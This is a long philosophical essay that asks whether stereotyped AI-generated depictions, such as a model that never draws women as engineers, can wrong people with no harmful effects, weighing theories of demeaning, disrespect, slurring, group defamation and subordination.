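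A person can be demeaned without feeling it. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, Chief Justice Earl Warren relied on psychological evidence that segregation made Black children feel inferior. Hellman thinks the meaning of segregation was enough to condemn it, and that a judge who knew the culture could grasp that meaning without data about the children. South Africa's prison on Robben Island made Nelson Mandela and other Black prisoners wear short pants, the clothing of boys, while other prisoners wore long ones. Hellman argues that the rule wronged Mandela even though he kept his dignity and was not humiliated. She also argues that the city of Montgomery, Alabama, demeaned Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a bus, whether or not its rule shook her self-esteem.

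### Whether the power condition is about effects in disguise

Power usually matters because of what people can do with it. An effects-only theorist may therefore suspect that Hellman's view still depends on consequences, and that a message from the powerful is worse simply because it tends to do more damage.

Hellman replies by comparing demeaning someone to giving an order. A boss's order is still an order if the employee ignores it. An employee who tells the boss what to do has only made a rude request, even if the boss complies. So an act may require power without requiring success. In the same way, Montgomery could demean Parks even though she defied it, because its police could arrest her.

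This shows that a power condition need not be about effects, but it doesn't show why power should make a message wrong. A boss's order is binding because workplace rules authorize her to give it, and no comparable rule authorizes anyone to lower another person's moral worth. Hellman describes the relevant power as what one party can do to the other, such as fire, jail or mock her. But almost anybody can mock almost anybody, so if that ability is enough, the condition excludes very little. If the condition requires something like the ability to fire or jail, someone who thinks only effects matter will say that the message matters as a sign of what the powerful person may do next. Hellman could answer that the threat is part of what the act means now, even if nobody carries it out. That answer is coherent, but people who doubt that meanings matter apart from effects probably won't be convinced.

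The condition also seems to excuse some people too easily. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hotels to turn guests away because of their race, but it exempts people who rent out rooms in their own homes, an exception nicknamed after a hypothetical Mrs. Murphy. According to Hellman, Mrs. Murphy's refusal expresses much the same message as the hotel's, but she has less power, so she is less likely to demean the traveler. She may only insult or humiliate him. Hellman does not base this on the number of rooms each controls, and she accepts that if every homeowner in a region refused Black travelers, the effect could be quite large. That concession helps to separate her theory from one about effects. But a traveler whom every household turns away might reasonably think that the town as a whole has demeaned him, even though no single homeowner has much power.

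Moreau offers a counterexample between equals, in which a male student keeps a female classmate out of his study group because she is a woman. Hellman could say that he insults her without demeaning her, and that insults can be wrong too. She could also say that he has more power than it seems, because he draws on the advantages men have in their society. But then the power condition is about the standing of groups rather than what one person can do to another. Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, says she increasingly thinks that discrimination can be wrong in more than one way. On that view, wrongful discrimination doesn't always have to be demeaning.

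### Scanlon on the meaning of discriminatory acts

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), also thinks that the meaning of an act can make discrimination wrong, but he defines meaning differently. For Scanlon, it is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do the act for the reasons he has. Meaning in this sense usually affects what we should think of the agent, not whether he may do the act. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Scanlon treats discrimination as an exception. An employer who may dismiss staff for many reasons can still act impermissibly by dismissing a woman because she is a woman.

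Scanlon's version gives the agent's reasons a larger role than Hellman's does. Suppose a new manager inherits a demeaning seating rule and keeps it without ever thinking about it. On Hellman's theory, the rule demeans people regardless of why he keeps it. On Scanlon's, we have to ask what his willingness to keep it shows about his attitude toward them. In AI, Scanlon's version applies most clearly to a developer who knows that a model never draws women as engineers and releases it anyway because fixing it would be a nuisance. It applies less clearly to a developer who had no way of knowing.

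### Whether anyone has a claim against a message

Hellman's critics can also ask what right a demeaning message violates. One skeptical reviewer of her book argues that people wrong others by infringing their rights over their bodies and property, or perhaps by treating them unfairly or with contempt. A demeaning act need not do any of these things, and Hellman herself denies that it requires contempt. Hellman also can't reply that demeaning people is wrong but wrongs nobody, because she thinks it wrongs the people it demeans. The reviewer imagines a custom in which Black men tip their hats to white men, who don't tip theirs in return. He finds it hard to see whom the custom wrongs if everyone follows it voluntarily and nobody disapproves.

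Many readers will think the custom does wrong Black men, but they may be imagining the society that would produce it. As the reviewer says, such a custom would probably not be voluntary. But his argument has a weakness, because he assumes that people owe one another nothing beyond fairness and respect for rights. Hellman's theory amounts to the claim that people also owe each other recognition as equals, so an argument that leaves out this duty can't refute her.

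Hellman's 2020 essay contains a better example. Some remote Indigenous communities in Canada lack safe drinking water. If a remote non-Indigenous community lacked it too, its members would be just as thirsty, and the failure to provide it would violate the same human right. But Hellman thinks only the first failure is discriminatory, because it also carries a derogatory meaning connected with stereotypes of Indigenous people as dirty. The comparison makes it plausible that a message can add to a wrong, but it doesn't establish that the message would be wrong alone, since people in both places lack water. Nearly all of Hellman's examples likewise involve a tangible harm alongside the message. Parks faced arrest, and the traveler had to look for somewhere else to sleep.

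### From treating people to depicting them

Neither Hellman's theory nor Anderson and Pildes's covers depictions as it stands, so neither extends directly to AI outputs. Hellman's theory is about treating people differently, and a picture doesn't treat anyone in any way. Anderson and Pildes allow that art can express attitudes, but on their definition someone suffers an expressive harm only when others treat her according to a bad principle.

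The model's rule for filling in an unstated gender distinguishes men from women, and a critic might count that as the treatment, but the rule doesn't assign seats or jobs to anybody. A more promising option is to drop the requirement that there be such treatment. One of Hellman's examples of disrespect is spitting on someone, which need not involve distinguishing between people, and she explains why demeaning is wrong by referring only to the message and the power behind it. Suppose a city commissions a mural for its courthouse in which Black citizens kneel before white ones, while the judges give everyone the same fair hearing. The mural expresses roughly what the seating rule expressed, and the court has power over everyone who walks in. Someone who accepts Hellman's account of the bus therefore has little reason to excuse the mural.

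If Hellman is right about the bus, it seems that depictions can demean. But the critic can no longer rely on all the support that the theory gets from discrimination cases. Someone could condemn the seating rule because it forced Parks to choose between the back of the bus and jail, and still consistently think that the mural is ugly but wrongs nobody.

The extension also covers some private cases. In Anderson and Pildes's sense, a meaning is public if people could recognize it by shared standards, so an act can express something without an audience. A kneeling figure would mean the same in a locked room. The economist's private picture isn't exempt just because nobody else sees it, though it can't send a message to women who never see it. Whether it demeans them depends on what it expresses and who is responsible for it.

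### Whether a stereotyped picture ranks people

The mural ranks people by their posture. A picture of one man at a drafting table contains no women, so it could rank women only by leaving them out. A single picture can hardly do that, just as one Black passenger who chooses a back seat can hardly express what the seating rule expressed. If there is a message, it probably comes from the pattern, such as a model drawing no women in response to 100 requests for an engineer.

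Even the pattern may not meet Hellman's standard, which she has acknowledged may be too demanding because few modern laws express that anyone is of lesser moral worth. Her main example is a California constitutional amendment that limited marriage to opposite-sex couples. A federal appeals court read it as a message that gay people were worth less, while the amendment's supporters said it expressed a view about marriage, not people. Hellman thinks such a law may disparage gay people without denying their equal worth. In a note, she credits Hanoch Sheinman with raising the same difficulty about gender roles, since someone may believe that men and women are suited to different tasks without believing that women matter less.

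Sheinman's point applies to nurses and engineers. A pattern of male engineers may suggest that women lack the talent or the taste for engineering. That would insult their abilities, like the teacher's remark about singing, and many women would have good reason to resent it. But it doesn't express that their interests count for less. A critic can reply that people have long used claims about women's abilities to justify denying them education and authority, so in context a message about ability is also a message about rank. This reply is least convincing for outputs like a male engineer alone at his desk. It is more convincing if a model asked for a boss and an assistant always makes the man the boss, because that shows women taking orders from men. Crawford's example of a system that represents Black people as inherently criminal is stronger still, because people often think that criminals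 deserve less concern.

Hellman responds to the worry about her standard by arguing that people can also express disrespect by giving too little weight to someone's interests. A child who leaves dirty dishes in the kitchen shows disrespect for the parent who has to cook there, without meaning anything symbolic by it. That is too minor to demean anyone, but Hellman thinks that ignoring people's interests can demean them when it affects something as important as their ability to work or marry. An employer who won't hire a disabled worker because adapting the workplace is expensive might be an example.

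A developer who never considers how a model depicts women could resemble the employer, provided the outputs put something important to women at risk. In a no-effect case, the outputs create no such risk. The developer may still have been reckless if she couldn't have known that the outputs would be harmless, but then the fault is in how she made her decision, not in what the pictures express.

### Whether a widely used model has the required power

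On Hellman's view, even a depiction that ranks people demeans them only if it comes from someone with power over them. Most of her examples involve a specific power, such as a boss's power to fire an employee or the Montgomery police's power to arrest Parks. The developer of an image generator has no such power over women engineers, except those it employs.

A large developer does have reach. Hellman says that a hotel owner speaks in a louder voice than Mrs. Murphy because a business of some size has power in the social system, and by that standard a model with millions of users could have a very loud voice. But a speaker can have reach without having power over people, just as a popular song can reach everyone in a country without giving the singer authority over any of them. And if reach matters because more people will see and absorb the message, the effects-only theorist is right about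 the power condition.

A critic could argue instead that a model becomes powerful when people rely on it to show them what is normal. A textbook publisher has some of this power, since teachers and pupils treat its pictures as a standard. If people came to treat the engineer a model draws by default as the standard engineer, the developer would have similar power, perhaps more than any single publisher. This claim about social standing could be true even if the pictures changed nobody's mind, but supporting it would require evidence of how people regard the outputs, which a count of users doesn't provide.

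The power condition is easier to satisfy when someone who already has power uses the picture. An engineering firm might ask a model to illustrate its recruitment brochure, then print 20 pictures in which men design bridges and women bring them coffee. The firm decides who gets hired, so it has the kind of power over applicants that Hellman describes, and the brochure would plausibly demean women who apply there even if none of them were discouraged. A hobbyist who generated the same pictures and hung them in his garage would at most be insulting women.

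## The view that the wrong lies in disrespect for the people depicted

The hobbyist with the pictures in his garage has no power over women engineers, and perhaps nobody else ever goes in there. Many people would still think badly of what he is doing, and the obvious explanation is his attitude, since he looks down on women and enjoys pictures that present them as inferior. Disrespect accounts build on this explanation by locating the wrong of an act in the agent's view of other people, or in how much weight the agent gives their interests when deciding what to do. Hellman thinks an act can demean people whatever the agent thinks of them, but on a disrespect account the act wrongs them only if there is a fault in the agent's thinking.

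### From false beliefs to failures of consideration

The law professor Larry Alexander gave an early version of this view in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong* (1992). He held that if someone mistakenly judges a person to have less moral worth and treats her accordingly, the treatment is wrong however slight its effects. A developer who made a model draw only men because he thought women mattered less might fit this description, if drawing counts as treatment. The description would not fit a developer who thought women mattered equally but lacked aptitude for engineering, since his mistake is about ability.

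The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from Lippert-Rasmussen in which animals and humans have equal moral status, and two scientists perform the same painful experiments on animals. One scientist falsely believes that animals matter less, while the other knows that they matter equally and goes ahead anyway. Only the first acts on a false judgment of worth, yet the second seems at least as bad. Alexander later abandoned his account. In *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (2016), he reviewed the available explanations, including his own, and found none persuasive.

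Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for people's personhood, and disrespect in his sense doesn't require a false belief or hostility. Respecting people means trying to find out what their interests are and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's unless there is a good reason to discount them. Both scientists fail to do this, and a developer who never wonders how women would like a model to depict them might fail too.

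But equal weight is a comparative standard. Thomsen (2023) specifies the comparison in *No Disrespect—But That Account Does Not Explain What Is Morally Bad*, before arguing against the account. Suppose one employer gives the interests of group D half their real weight and those of group B full weight, while another gives D's interests full weight and B's double. Both give D half the consideration they give B, relative to what each group is due, so both disrespect D equally. By this standard, a developer who gives everybody's interest in how a model depicts them a tenth of its real weight is careless but does not disrespect women. A critic would need evidence that she discounts women's interests more than men's, for example that she fixes the errors men complain about and ignores the rest.

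### Treating people as individuals

In the 1960s, the gay rights activist Barbara Gittings carried a rally sign saying that homosexuals should be judged as individuals. Beeghly (2025), writing about her book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, uses the sign to introduce the popular idea that stereotyping wrongs people by ignoring their individuality. But the most natural interpretations of the sign are too broad, because they would make it wrong even to notice from someone's looks that she is a woman.

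Eidelson interprets treating someone as an individual more narrowly, as giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life and not belittling her capacity to make her own choices. A bank that denies a careful saver a loan because people from her neighborhood tend to default may fail her in this way. But the man at the drafting table in a generated picture has not shaped a life or made any choices. The requirement applies more naturally when an AI misrepresents a real person, as when a woman tells a chatbot about her engineering career and it draws her as a man.

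In *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), the philosopher Lawrence Blum says that stereotyping involves failing to see people as individuals, keeping them at a moral distance, and failing to see the diversity within a group. Images can have the last fault even if they depict no real person. For example, a hundred pictures of engineers without a single woman leave out diversity that exists. But Blum defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalizations that people hold on to despite counterevidence, which makes his account hard to use against accurate outputs. A model that shows 20 women in 100 images, when women are 20 percent of the workforce, seems to avoid the charge.

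According to Puddifoot's (2026) review of Beeghly's book, Beeghly defines stereotyping an individual as judging that person by group membership. On this definition, stereotypes don't have to be false, and stereotyping isn't always wrong. In a talk called *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, Beeghly proposed that it is wrong when it is disrespectful or causes harm. In her book, she rejects any single test. She considers prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality, lost freedom and the failure to treat people as individuals, and argues that none covers every case. Instead, the wrongs tend to occur in clusters, and she thinks there are systematic reasons for this.

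This is a believable description of ordinary stereotyping, but it gives little guidance about an artificial case in which only part of the cluster is present. A no-effect case involves no harm or new loss of freedom, which leaves only a possible charge of prejudice or disrespect. Puddifoot objects that Beeghly's theory offers no way to settle disputes over whether a given act is wrongful, or whether its benefits outweigh the disrespect. The economist's picture would raise such a dispute.

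### Slurs that affect nobody

In *No Harm, Still Foul*, the philosophers Ralph DiFranco and Andrew Morgan (2022) argue from cases of slurring that have no effects. They define slurring as any act that a member of the target group could reasonably interpret as disparaging them for belonging to it. Mimicking an accent can be slurring even if no slur word is used. Their other examples include blackface and the swastika, so a picture could presumably qualify.

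DiFranco and Morgan describe a case in which two bigots use a slur with each other when nobody else is present. In another, a bigot uses it alone, either aloud or silently in his head. All of them are already as prejudiced as they can be, so the words neither hurt anyone nor make the speakers worse. The bigots know this, so they aren't taking a risk. DiFranco and Morgan think that the bigots still do something wrong.

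An effects-only theorist might say that slurs keep bigotry alive. DiFranco and Morgan reply that the speakers' social media feeds might have kept it alive anyway. The theorist could also use Arneson's suggestion that a rule against all such acts does more good than judging case by case. DiFranco and Morgan imagine that every racist has been banished to an island where they can't harm anyone. A rule permitting racist jokes only there might do more good than a complete ban, because the islanders enjoy them, but the jokes would still seem objectionable.

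They also find it strange that, if only effects matter, a mild bigot does wrong by muttering a slur to himself but an extreme bigot, who can't get any worse, doesn't. This argument is weaker. Nobody finds it strange that one more cigarette does little to a man who has already ruined his lungs. An effects-only theorist can say that the extreme bigot is the worse person even though his muttering does less damage.

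DiFranco and Morgan's own explanation depends on distinguishing expressing an attitude from merely revealing it, and from the effects of expressing it. A patient who tells her therapist "I hate gay people" to report something she wants to change reveals her hatred without expressing it in their sense, and she can consistently disavow it in her next sentence. A bigot who says the same words to express his hatred can't, because he is endorsing it. To express a derogatory attitude, then, is to intentionally do something that both manifests and endorses it, whether or not the words hurt anybody.

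A man who uses a slur only to fit in with racist friends commits himself to contempt he doesn't feel, much as a liar commits himself to a claim he doesn't believe.

DiFranco and Morgan then propose the inheritance principle, which holds that if a derogatory attitude is morally defective, it is pro tanto wrong to express it. "Pro tanto" means there is a genuine moral reason against the act, which other reasons may outweigh. An undercover agent who slurs people to keep his cover in a white supremacist group may be justified overall, but he has still done something he can reasonably regret.

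The principle needs an account of what makes an attitude defective apart from its effects. DiFranco and Morgan take theirs from the philosopher Macalester Bell, who thinks we owe each other affective openness, which means being ready to appreciate people's good qualities and not responding to them with ill will unless they have given us good reason. DiFranco and Morgan think that attitudes that rank a group low in some nonmoral respect, such as regarding women as physically weak, can also violate this duty. On their account, contempt for women's engineering talent can therefore be wrong even in someone who thinks women's interests matter as much as men's. Alexander's account doesn't cover this case, and Hellman's has difficulty covering it.

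### Testing the inheritance principle

Some of the best evidence for the principle comes from people who don't hold the attitude they express, because bad character can't easily explain what is wrong with their acts. DiFranco and Morgan adapt an example about an old man in Nazi Germany who hates the regime but can protect his pension by giving the Nazi salute. Nobody cares about his political opinions, so saluting would influence no one, yet he has a good reason not to do it.

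That reason might not come from anything he owes to others, though. He may refuse because saluting would betray his own convictions, in which case he would let himself down by giving in but would not wrong the regime's victims. A bad act that wrongs nobody else is not enough to support the claim that a stereotyped output wrongs the people it depicts. DiFranco and Morgan do say that everyone is owed affective openness, which suggests that slurring wrongs its targets, but they leave open whether simply having a defective attitude always wrongs somebody.

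It is also unclear what counts as endorsement when nobody is listening. An actor who rehearses a bigot's lines alone at home says the same words as the solitary bigot but endorses nothing, presumably because he doesn't mean them. The undercover agent doesn't mean his words either, but he makes a commitment in front of people who take it seriously. So endorsement seems to require either sincerity or an audience, and the principle probably doesn't apply to someone who is both alone and insincere.

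DiFranco and Morgan also face a problem about evidence. They want to move the burden of proof from the targets to the speaker. They say that to condemn an act, we need only know that a member of the target group could reasonably perceive it as expressing a defective attitude. But they define expression as something a person does intentionally, and they treat a Freudian slip as unobjectionable. A reasonable listener may mistake a slip for an endorsement. Either the listener's interpretation settles the matter, and the slip is wrong after all, or it is only evidence, which the speaker can rebut by showing that he endorsed nothing.

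### Whether disrespect makes an act wrong

Thomsen agrees that disrespect reflects badly on people and can make them blameworthy, but he denies that it counts against what they do. He supports this distinction with cases in which the same act is done sometimes with disrespect and sometimes without it. The effects-only theorist relies on the same distinction in replying that a secretly sexist employer has a bad character but commits no wrong.

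Adam, a student, is deciding whether to invite Fatima and Christopher to join a study group. Because Fatima is Arab, he gives less weight to how much she would benefit. But he also enjoys socializing with Arab people, which exactly makes up for the lower weight, so he invites them both. Adam has disrespected Fatima as much as if he had left her out. Thomsen thinks something is wrong with Adam but not with the invitation.

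Not everyone will share that intuition. If Fatima found out how Adam had weighed her interests, she might well feel he had wronged her, even though she got her place. The case also bears more on Eidelson's account than on DiFranco and Morgan's, because the invitation doesn't express Adam's discounting of her interests.

Thomsen's other comparison is more persuasive. In Slavny and Parr's case, Helen keeps dark-skinned applicants out of Cambridge because of her prejudice but secures them places at Oxford. Thomsen imagines a Helen without any prejudice who does the same thing because of a drunken bet that she could subvert admissions along racial lines without getting caught. She gives the applicants' interests full weight and makes sure they are no worse off. Thomsen finds her conduct about as bad as the original Helen's. If so, people may be bothered by the original case because an official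 abuses her position, which would be wrong even without disrespect.

Someone who thinks disrespect can make an act wrong might not think the same of pictures. Arneson imagines a spiteful philosopher stabbing a voodoo doll of Justin Bieber, who never learns of it. According to Thomsen, Parr responds that disrespect bears on whether an act is permissible only if the act affects the person disrespected. Helen's decisions affect her applicants, although they don't harm them. The economist's picture affects no woman in the occupation, so on Parr's view disrespect can't make it wrong. Parr's restriction also makes it harder to say that disrespect makes the racist's wasted vote wrong, unless voting on someone's application counts as affecting her whatever the result.

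### Looking for the disrespectful agent

All these accounts need an agent, and a generated picture seems to lack one. Whether a model can have attitudes is a separate dispute, but if it has none, it can't endorse contempt. A stereotyped default is in some ways more like a Freudian slip, because it reveals associations in the training data that nobody chose to endorse. DiFranco and Morgan's definition excludes slips.

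The people involved with the model do have attitudes. A user who asks for degrading pictures of women and enjoys them alone closely resembles the solitary bigot, so the inheritance principle applies to him fairly easily. The economist, by contrast, wanted a picture of a worker and did not endorse anything.

A developer shows disrespect in Eidelson's sense if he knows that women object to a model's defaults and keeps them because he doesn't care what women think. But the fault lies in his decision, and it would be the same if a bug later made the model draw as many women as men. A disrespect account therefore gives no grounds for condemning the pictures themselves.

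### Whom a picture of nobody could wrong

DiFranco and Morgan distinguish the person a bigot calls a slur from the group the slur is a term for. The person may not belong to that group, as when a bigot uses an anti-gay slur for a straight woman. A generated image of an invented woman can target only women as a group, and an image of a male engineer doesn't even depict a woman, though women are the ones who might complain.

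The user is at least a real person with a connection to the output. A woman engineer who asks for an engineer and gets a man could say that the output left out people like her. But she got what she asked for, so it is hard to say what else the developer owed her. The economist has even less to complain about, and if she isn't a woman in that occupation, the message wasn't about her. Even if users were wronged, that would also leave out most of the people the critic is worried about.

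Saying that the picture wrongs women engineers as a group raises the question of whether groups can have claims of their own. A company can, because it owns things and makes decisions, but women engineers as a group do neither. Saying that the picture wrongs each woman engineer avoids this problem, but then one private image wrongs all of them, including thousands who never hear of it. That isn't absurd, since one law can wrong millions of people, but a law applies to each of them, which the picture doesn't.

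Libel law has faced a similar problem. In 1858 an English judge said that if a man wrote that all lawyers were thieves, no particular lawyer could sue him unless something pointed to that lawyer. Some legislatures have made attacks on larger groups a public offense. An Illinois law, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1952, prohibited publications that portrayed a class of citizens as depraved or criminal because of their race or religion and exposed them to contempt. The law explicitly covered lithographs and moving pictures.

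The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends laws against group defamation in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), and he thinks they protect individuals. On his view, group defamation attacks each member's basic social standing through a characteristic the members share. People in a decent society can go about their business assured that others accept them as members in good standing, and a racist poster undermines that assurance. So, on his view, one picture can wrong many people without showing any of them.

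Waldron's argument supports only part of what a critic of AI outputs needs. He is concerned with vicious public attacks, such as portrayals of a minority as criminals or animals. A billboard of AI-generated pictures showing Black people as criminals could be such an attack, but a billboard showing a male engineer doesn't suggest that women aren't full members of society. The economist's picture is private, so his argument doesn't cover it. And to the extent that the assurance is people's confidence about how others will treat them, losing it is an effect, which a no-effect case rules out.

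### Discrimination without an identified victim

In the *Feryn* case (2008), a director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors said publicly that the company could not hire immigrants as fitters because customers didn't want them in their homes. A public equality body sued, although it had no rejected applicant to put forward. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the statement was direct discrimination in recruitment, and that this did not depend on identifying a complainant who claimed to be a victim.

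A critic of stereotyped outputs can cite *Feryn* to show that a complaint can succeed without an identifiable victim. But the court found the message discriminatory because such a statement is clearly likely to strongly discourage some candidates from applying, and so to hinder their access to jobs. The equality body didn't have to prove that the statement had deterred anyone, but the likelihood of deterrence was central to the reasoning. The court also thought that the law would fail to create an inclusive labor market if it applied only when a rejected candidate sued.

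The company could also try to show that its actual hiring did not follow the stated policy. That would be an odd defense if the message were the whole wrong, since fair hiring wouldn't change what the company had said. So *Feryn* is weak evidence against the effects-only view. Its closest parallel in AI is the engineering firm's recruitment brochure, whose pictures might deter women from applying even if no one could name a woman who had stayed away.

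## The view that a depiction can itself lower people's standing

The court in *Feryn* condemned the director's announcement for its likely effects. Some philosophers of language would say that the announcement also put immigrants below other applicants as soon as he made it, because a director decides who works for a company. This applies the constitutive claim that an act can itself be a lowering of someone's status and not merely cause one. If the claim also holds for generated pictures, a stereotyped output could wrong people without changing what anyone thinks or does.

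The standing that a depiction could lower has to be social. Many speakers have denied other people's moral worth, but no speaker can reduce it. Social standing is easier to lose because it depends at least partly on rules and on how other people regard and treat someone.

### Making a request and getting the salt

The constitutive claim relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between illocution and perlocution. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, explain it with the question "Can you pass the salt?" A diner who asks this makes a request, which is the illocution. The perlocution is whatever she brings about by asking, such as someone passing the salt, passing the pepper or throwing the salt. She has made a request even if the others hear her and ignore her.

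A no-effect case stipulates that there are no perlocutions (effects produced by speaking), but it may still include illocutions (acts performed in speaking). So a lot depends on whether lowering people's standing is an act, like asking for the salt, or an effect, like getting it.

Rae Langton argued in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) that a depiction can be an act in itself, as a request is. She was defending the law professor Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography subordinates women, meaning that it puts them in an inferior position and does not just encourage men to do so. Langton's clearest example is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who enacts a law that Black people may not vote. In doing so, he ranks Black people as inferior, makes discrimination against them legitimate, and takes a power away from them. All this happens when the law takes effect, even if the next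 election is years away. Langton argued that pornography could rank women as inferior and make their mistreatment legitimate in a similar way.

The legislator's words have this force because he has authority. The same sentence from a man in a bar changes nobody's rights. Langton accepted that pornography would need authority too, and suggested that it might have this authority for viewers who learn about sex from it. But Wodak (2024) notes in *Regulating speech* that attempts to explain ordinary speech this way have faced the persistent objection that the speakers lack the necessary authority and intentions.

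The legislator example does show that the constitutive claim is true of some speech. Suppose that at midnight a legislature strips women engineers of the right to approve bridge designs, then restores it at one in the morning, and nobody finds out. For that hour, the women had a lower legal status, although nobody thought, felt or did anything differently. Their status changed because, under the constitution, whatever the legislature enacts becomes law. No comparable rule makes a picture of a male engineer lower women's standing.

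### Authority without an office

Ishani Maitra's *Subordinating Speech* (2012) relaxes the authority requirement by allowing speakers to get authority from the people around them. In her example, a man loudly abuses an Arab woman in a crowded subway car, and the other passengers listen without objecting. He has no official position, but Maitra thinks their silence can give him the authority to rank the woman as inferior, much as friends who let one of them plan a trip give that person some authority over it.

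It is debatable whether frightened passengers license anything. The idea is even harder to apply to image generators, because each user sees only a few pictures. If a user doesn't know that a model never draws women as engineers, she can hardly be going along with that pattern when she accepts one picture of a man. The economist was alone with her picture, so there were no bystanders to go along with it. And people who ignore a billboard are not obviously deferring to it.

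Mary Kate McGowan goes further in *Just Words* (2019), the book that Wodak examines. She starts with exercitives, Austin's term for speech acts that exercise powers or influence and so can change what others may do. An order is the standard example, but McGowan argues that ordinary remarks can also be exercitives. If friends are discussing a football match and one starts talking about her vacation, a question about her hotel becomes appropriate, and another comment about the referee may no longer be. She has changed what the others may properly say without having authority over them, and perhaps without meaning to. According to McGowan, the same thing happens with social norms outside conversation.

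McGowan's main example is Steve, who works in an office with few women and boasts to a colleague, in degrading terms, about having sex with a woman. The colleague smiles and asks whether she has a sister. McGowan argues that Steve's remark temporarily makes it permissible to degrade women in the office, so that they count as second-class citizens there. Men in the office might then feel free to stare at women's legs or expect them to clean the refrigerator.

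McGowan says that such speech constitutes harm, but she means something different from the constitutive claim. As Wodak explains, she requires that the utterance enact a norm, that people follow the norm, and that harm result from their following it. On her account, constituting harm is therefore a special way of causing it. If nobody in the office behaves differently, Steve's remark doesn't constitute harm by this test.

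Enacting a degrading norm might still lower women's standing even if nobody follows it, but Wodak doubts that Steve enacts a norm at all. McGowan borrows her account of social norms from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people's commitment to such norms depends on what others do and expect. Mourners wear black because other mourners do, but people don't refrain from killing for that reason. Wodak thinks sexist speech usually changes listeners' moral beliefs rather than their social norms, since misogynists tend to stay misogynists even when they know they are in the minority.

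He also distinguishes changing norms from enacting them. Congress enacts a change when it certifies an election, while the leaders of a coup only cause one. To enact a norm, Steve would have to trigger a more general rule, just as the friend who changes the subject triggers the rule that remarks should be relevant. McGowan doesn't identify a general social rule under which Steve's boast would enact a norm that female employees should be more polite.

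The point about misogynists is probably too sweeping. Some men will make a sexist joke in one office but not in another, depending on what they think their colleagues will tolerate, and that looks like following a social norm. The missing rule is a more serious problem, especially for pictures, because it is hard to think of any social rule under which a drawing of a man at a drafting table would lower the standing of women engineers.

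Who is right about Steve makes no difference to the economist's picture. Social norms of this kind depend on people's expectations, and moral views are beliefs, so neither changes unless someone's mind changes.

Wodak still thinks Steve wrongs women. He thinks the best objection to the remark is that it degrades them, whatever its tangible effects. People can treat someone as an inferior without making her one, so a critic of AI outputs could drop the constitutive claim and still hold that a picture wrongs women by degrading them. The critic would then be back to Hellman's theory of demeaning, or something close to it.

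### Moreau on what subordination consists of

The problem may be that speech act theorists ask how words lower people's standing before settling what low standing is. Moreau, in *Discrimination and Subordination*, starts with low standing and describes four features that usually occur together when one social group is unjustly subordinate to another:

1. The group has less power and less authority, including the authority to be believed. Before the successful complaints against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, many actresses who complained of harassment were unable to get people to take their word for it.
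2. Its members have, or other people ascribe to them, traits that attract less deference or more censure.
3. Stereotypes make these differences seem reasonable.
4. Policies and buildings suit the dominant group and overlook others, whose needs then look odd. For example, a university department that meets from four to six makes things difficult for whoever has to collect the children from day care.

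Moreau calls the arrangements in the fourth item structural accommodations. They can be harmless. Shops that close at night inconvenience night-shift workers, but this wouldn't subordinate them if they were all judges and emergency doctors.

Moreau disagrees with Hellman on two points. First, Moreau thinks the power that matters is the power of social groups, not just of individuals. A white employee who spits at his Black boss in front of white colleagues can lower her social standing, even though he can't affect her position in the company. Hellman could accept this. But Moreau also thinks subordination involves more than messages. A restaurant that makes waitresses wear tight clothes and high heels sends a message about women, but it also makes it harder for the waitresses to move, denies them a choice that it gives to men, and elevates women who fit the image above those who don't.

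Replying to Hellman and other critics in *Discrimination Subordination And Deliberative Freedom A Reply To Critics Book Forum*, Moreau (2020) writes that Indigenous women in the Canadian communities without safe water cannot fulfill their cultural role as keepers of the water. They would suffer this loss even if nobody saw any meaning in the government's neglect.

Moreau's account explains more of what is bad about real discrimination than a theory of messages does, but most of what it adds is about effects. Only her claim that an act can express censure, as well as cause subordination, might apply to a case without effects. The signs on segregated drinking fountains read "Whites only" and "Colored". Because the word "only" appeared on just one of them, the signs implied that nobody who could use the white fountain would want to use the other. Moreau thinks the signs thereby marked Black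 people out as inferior. But she also says that marking people out as inferior takes more than sending a message, because it involves altering their situation, as a step at a shop door does when it stops a man in a wheelchair from getting in by himself. On her account, then, a picture that altered nobody's situation would probably not subordinate anyone.

Two of Moreau's examples involve pictures. Some restaurants with gender-neutral dress codes give new staff a training manual that shows only slim young women in the most feminine uniforms. In Toronto, a public art program displayed sketches of transit riders on trains and buses. Most of the sketches showed white men and only one showed a woman, although most riders belonged to visible minorities and many were women. When Moreau complained, the director told her the artists were just drawing what they saw. She thinks the program made the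 other riders invisible as normal passengers and so marked them as inferior.

The sketches are probably the closest parallel to a model that never draws a woman engineer. Their fault, though, was in the selection, since nobody could reasonably object to one drawing of a white teenager on a train. The transit authority also displayed them to the people they left out. The sketches misrepresented the ridership, so the accuracy defense wouldn't cover them. Moreau does say that statistically true stereotypes can subordinate, but her explanation also relies on effects, namely that using these stereotypes can perpetuate differences in power and limit the careers that women can imagine for themselves.

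### Whether generating an output entrenches a hierarchy

Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research apply Austin's distinction to AI more directly. They assume that language model outputs can be speech acts, which is disputed. They classify stereotyping and demeaning as illocutions, and representational harms as perlocutions.

On their definition, an output stereotypes people if it presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from another group, and implies that some characteristic is a sign of genuine membership. Their example is the sentence "Gay men are not very masculine", which suggests that a masculine gay man is not quite genuinely gay. An output demeans a group if it disempowers the group by presenting it as different, but without implying that any characteristic is a sign of genuine membership. Their example is a sentence calling bisexual people messed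 up. This notion of demeaning is broader than Hellman's because it doesn't require the speaker to have power over anyone, and even praise can qualify, such as saying that some group is brave in the face of adversity.

According to Corvi and colleagues, stereotyped outputs do harm by entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. They hold that this happens when the model generates the output, though effects on people's beliefs and feelings may come later. If they are right, a stereotyped output does harm even if nobody acts on it.

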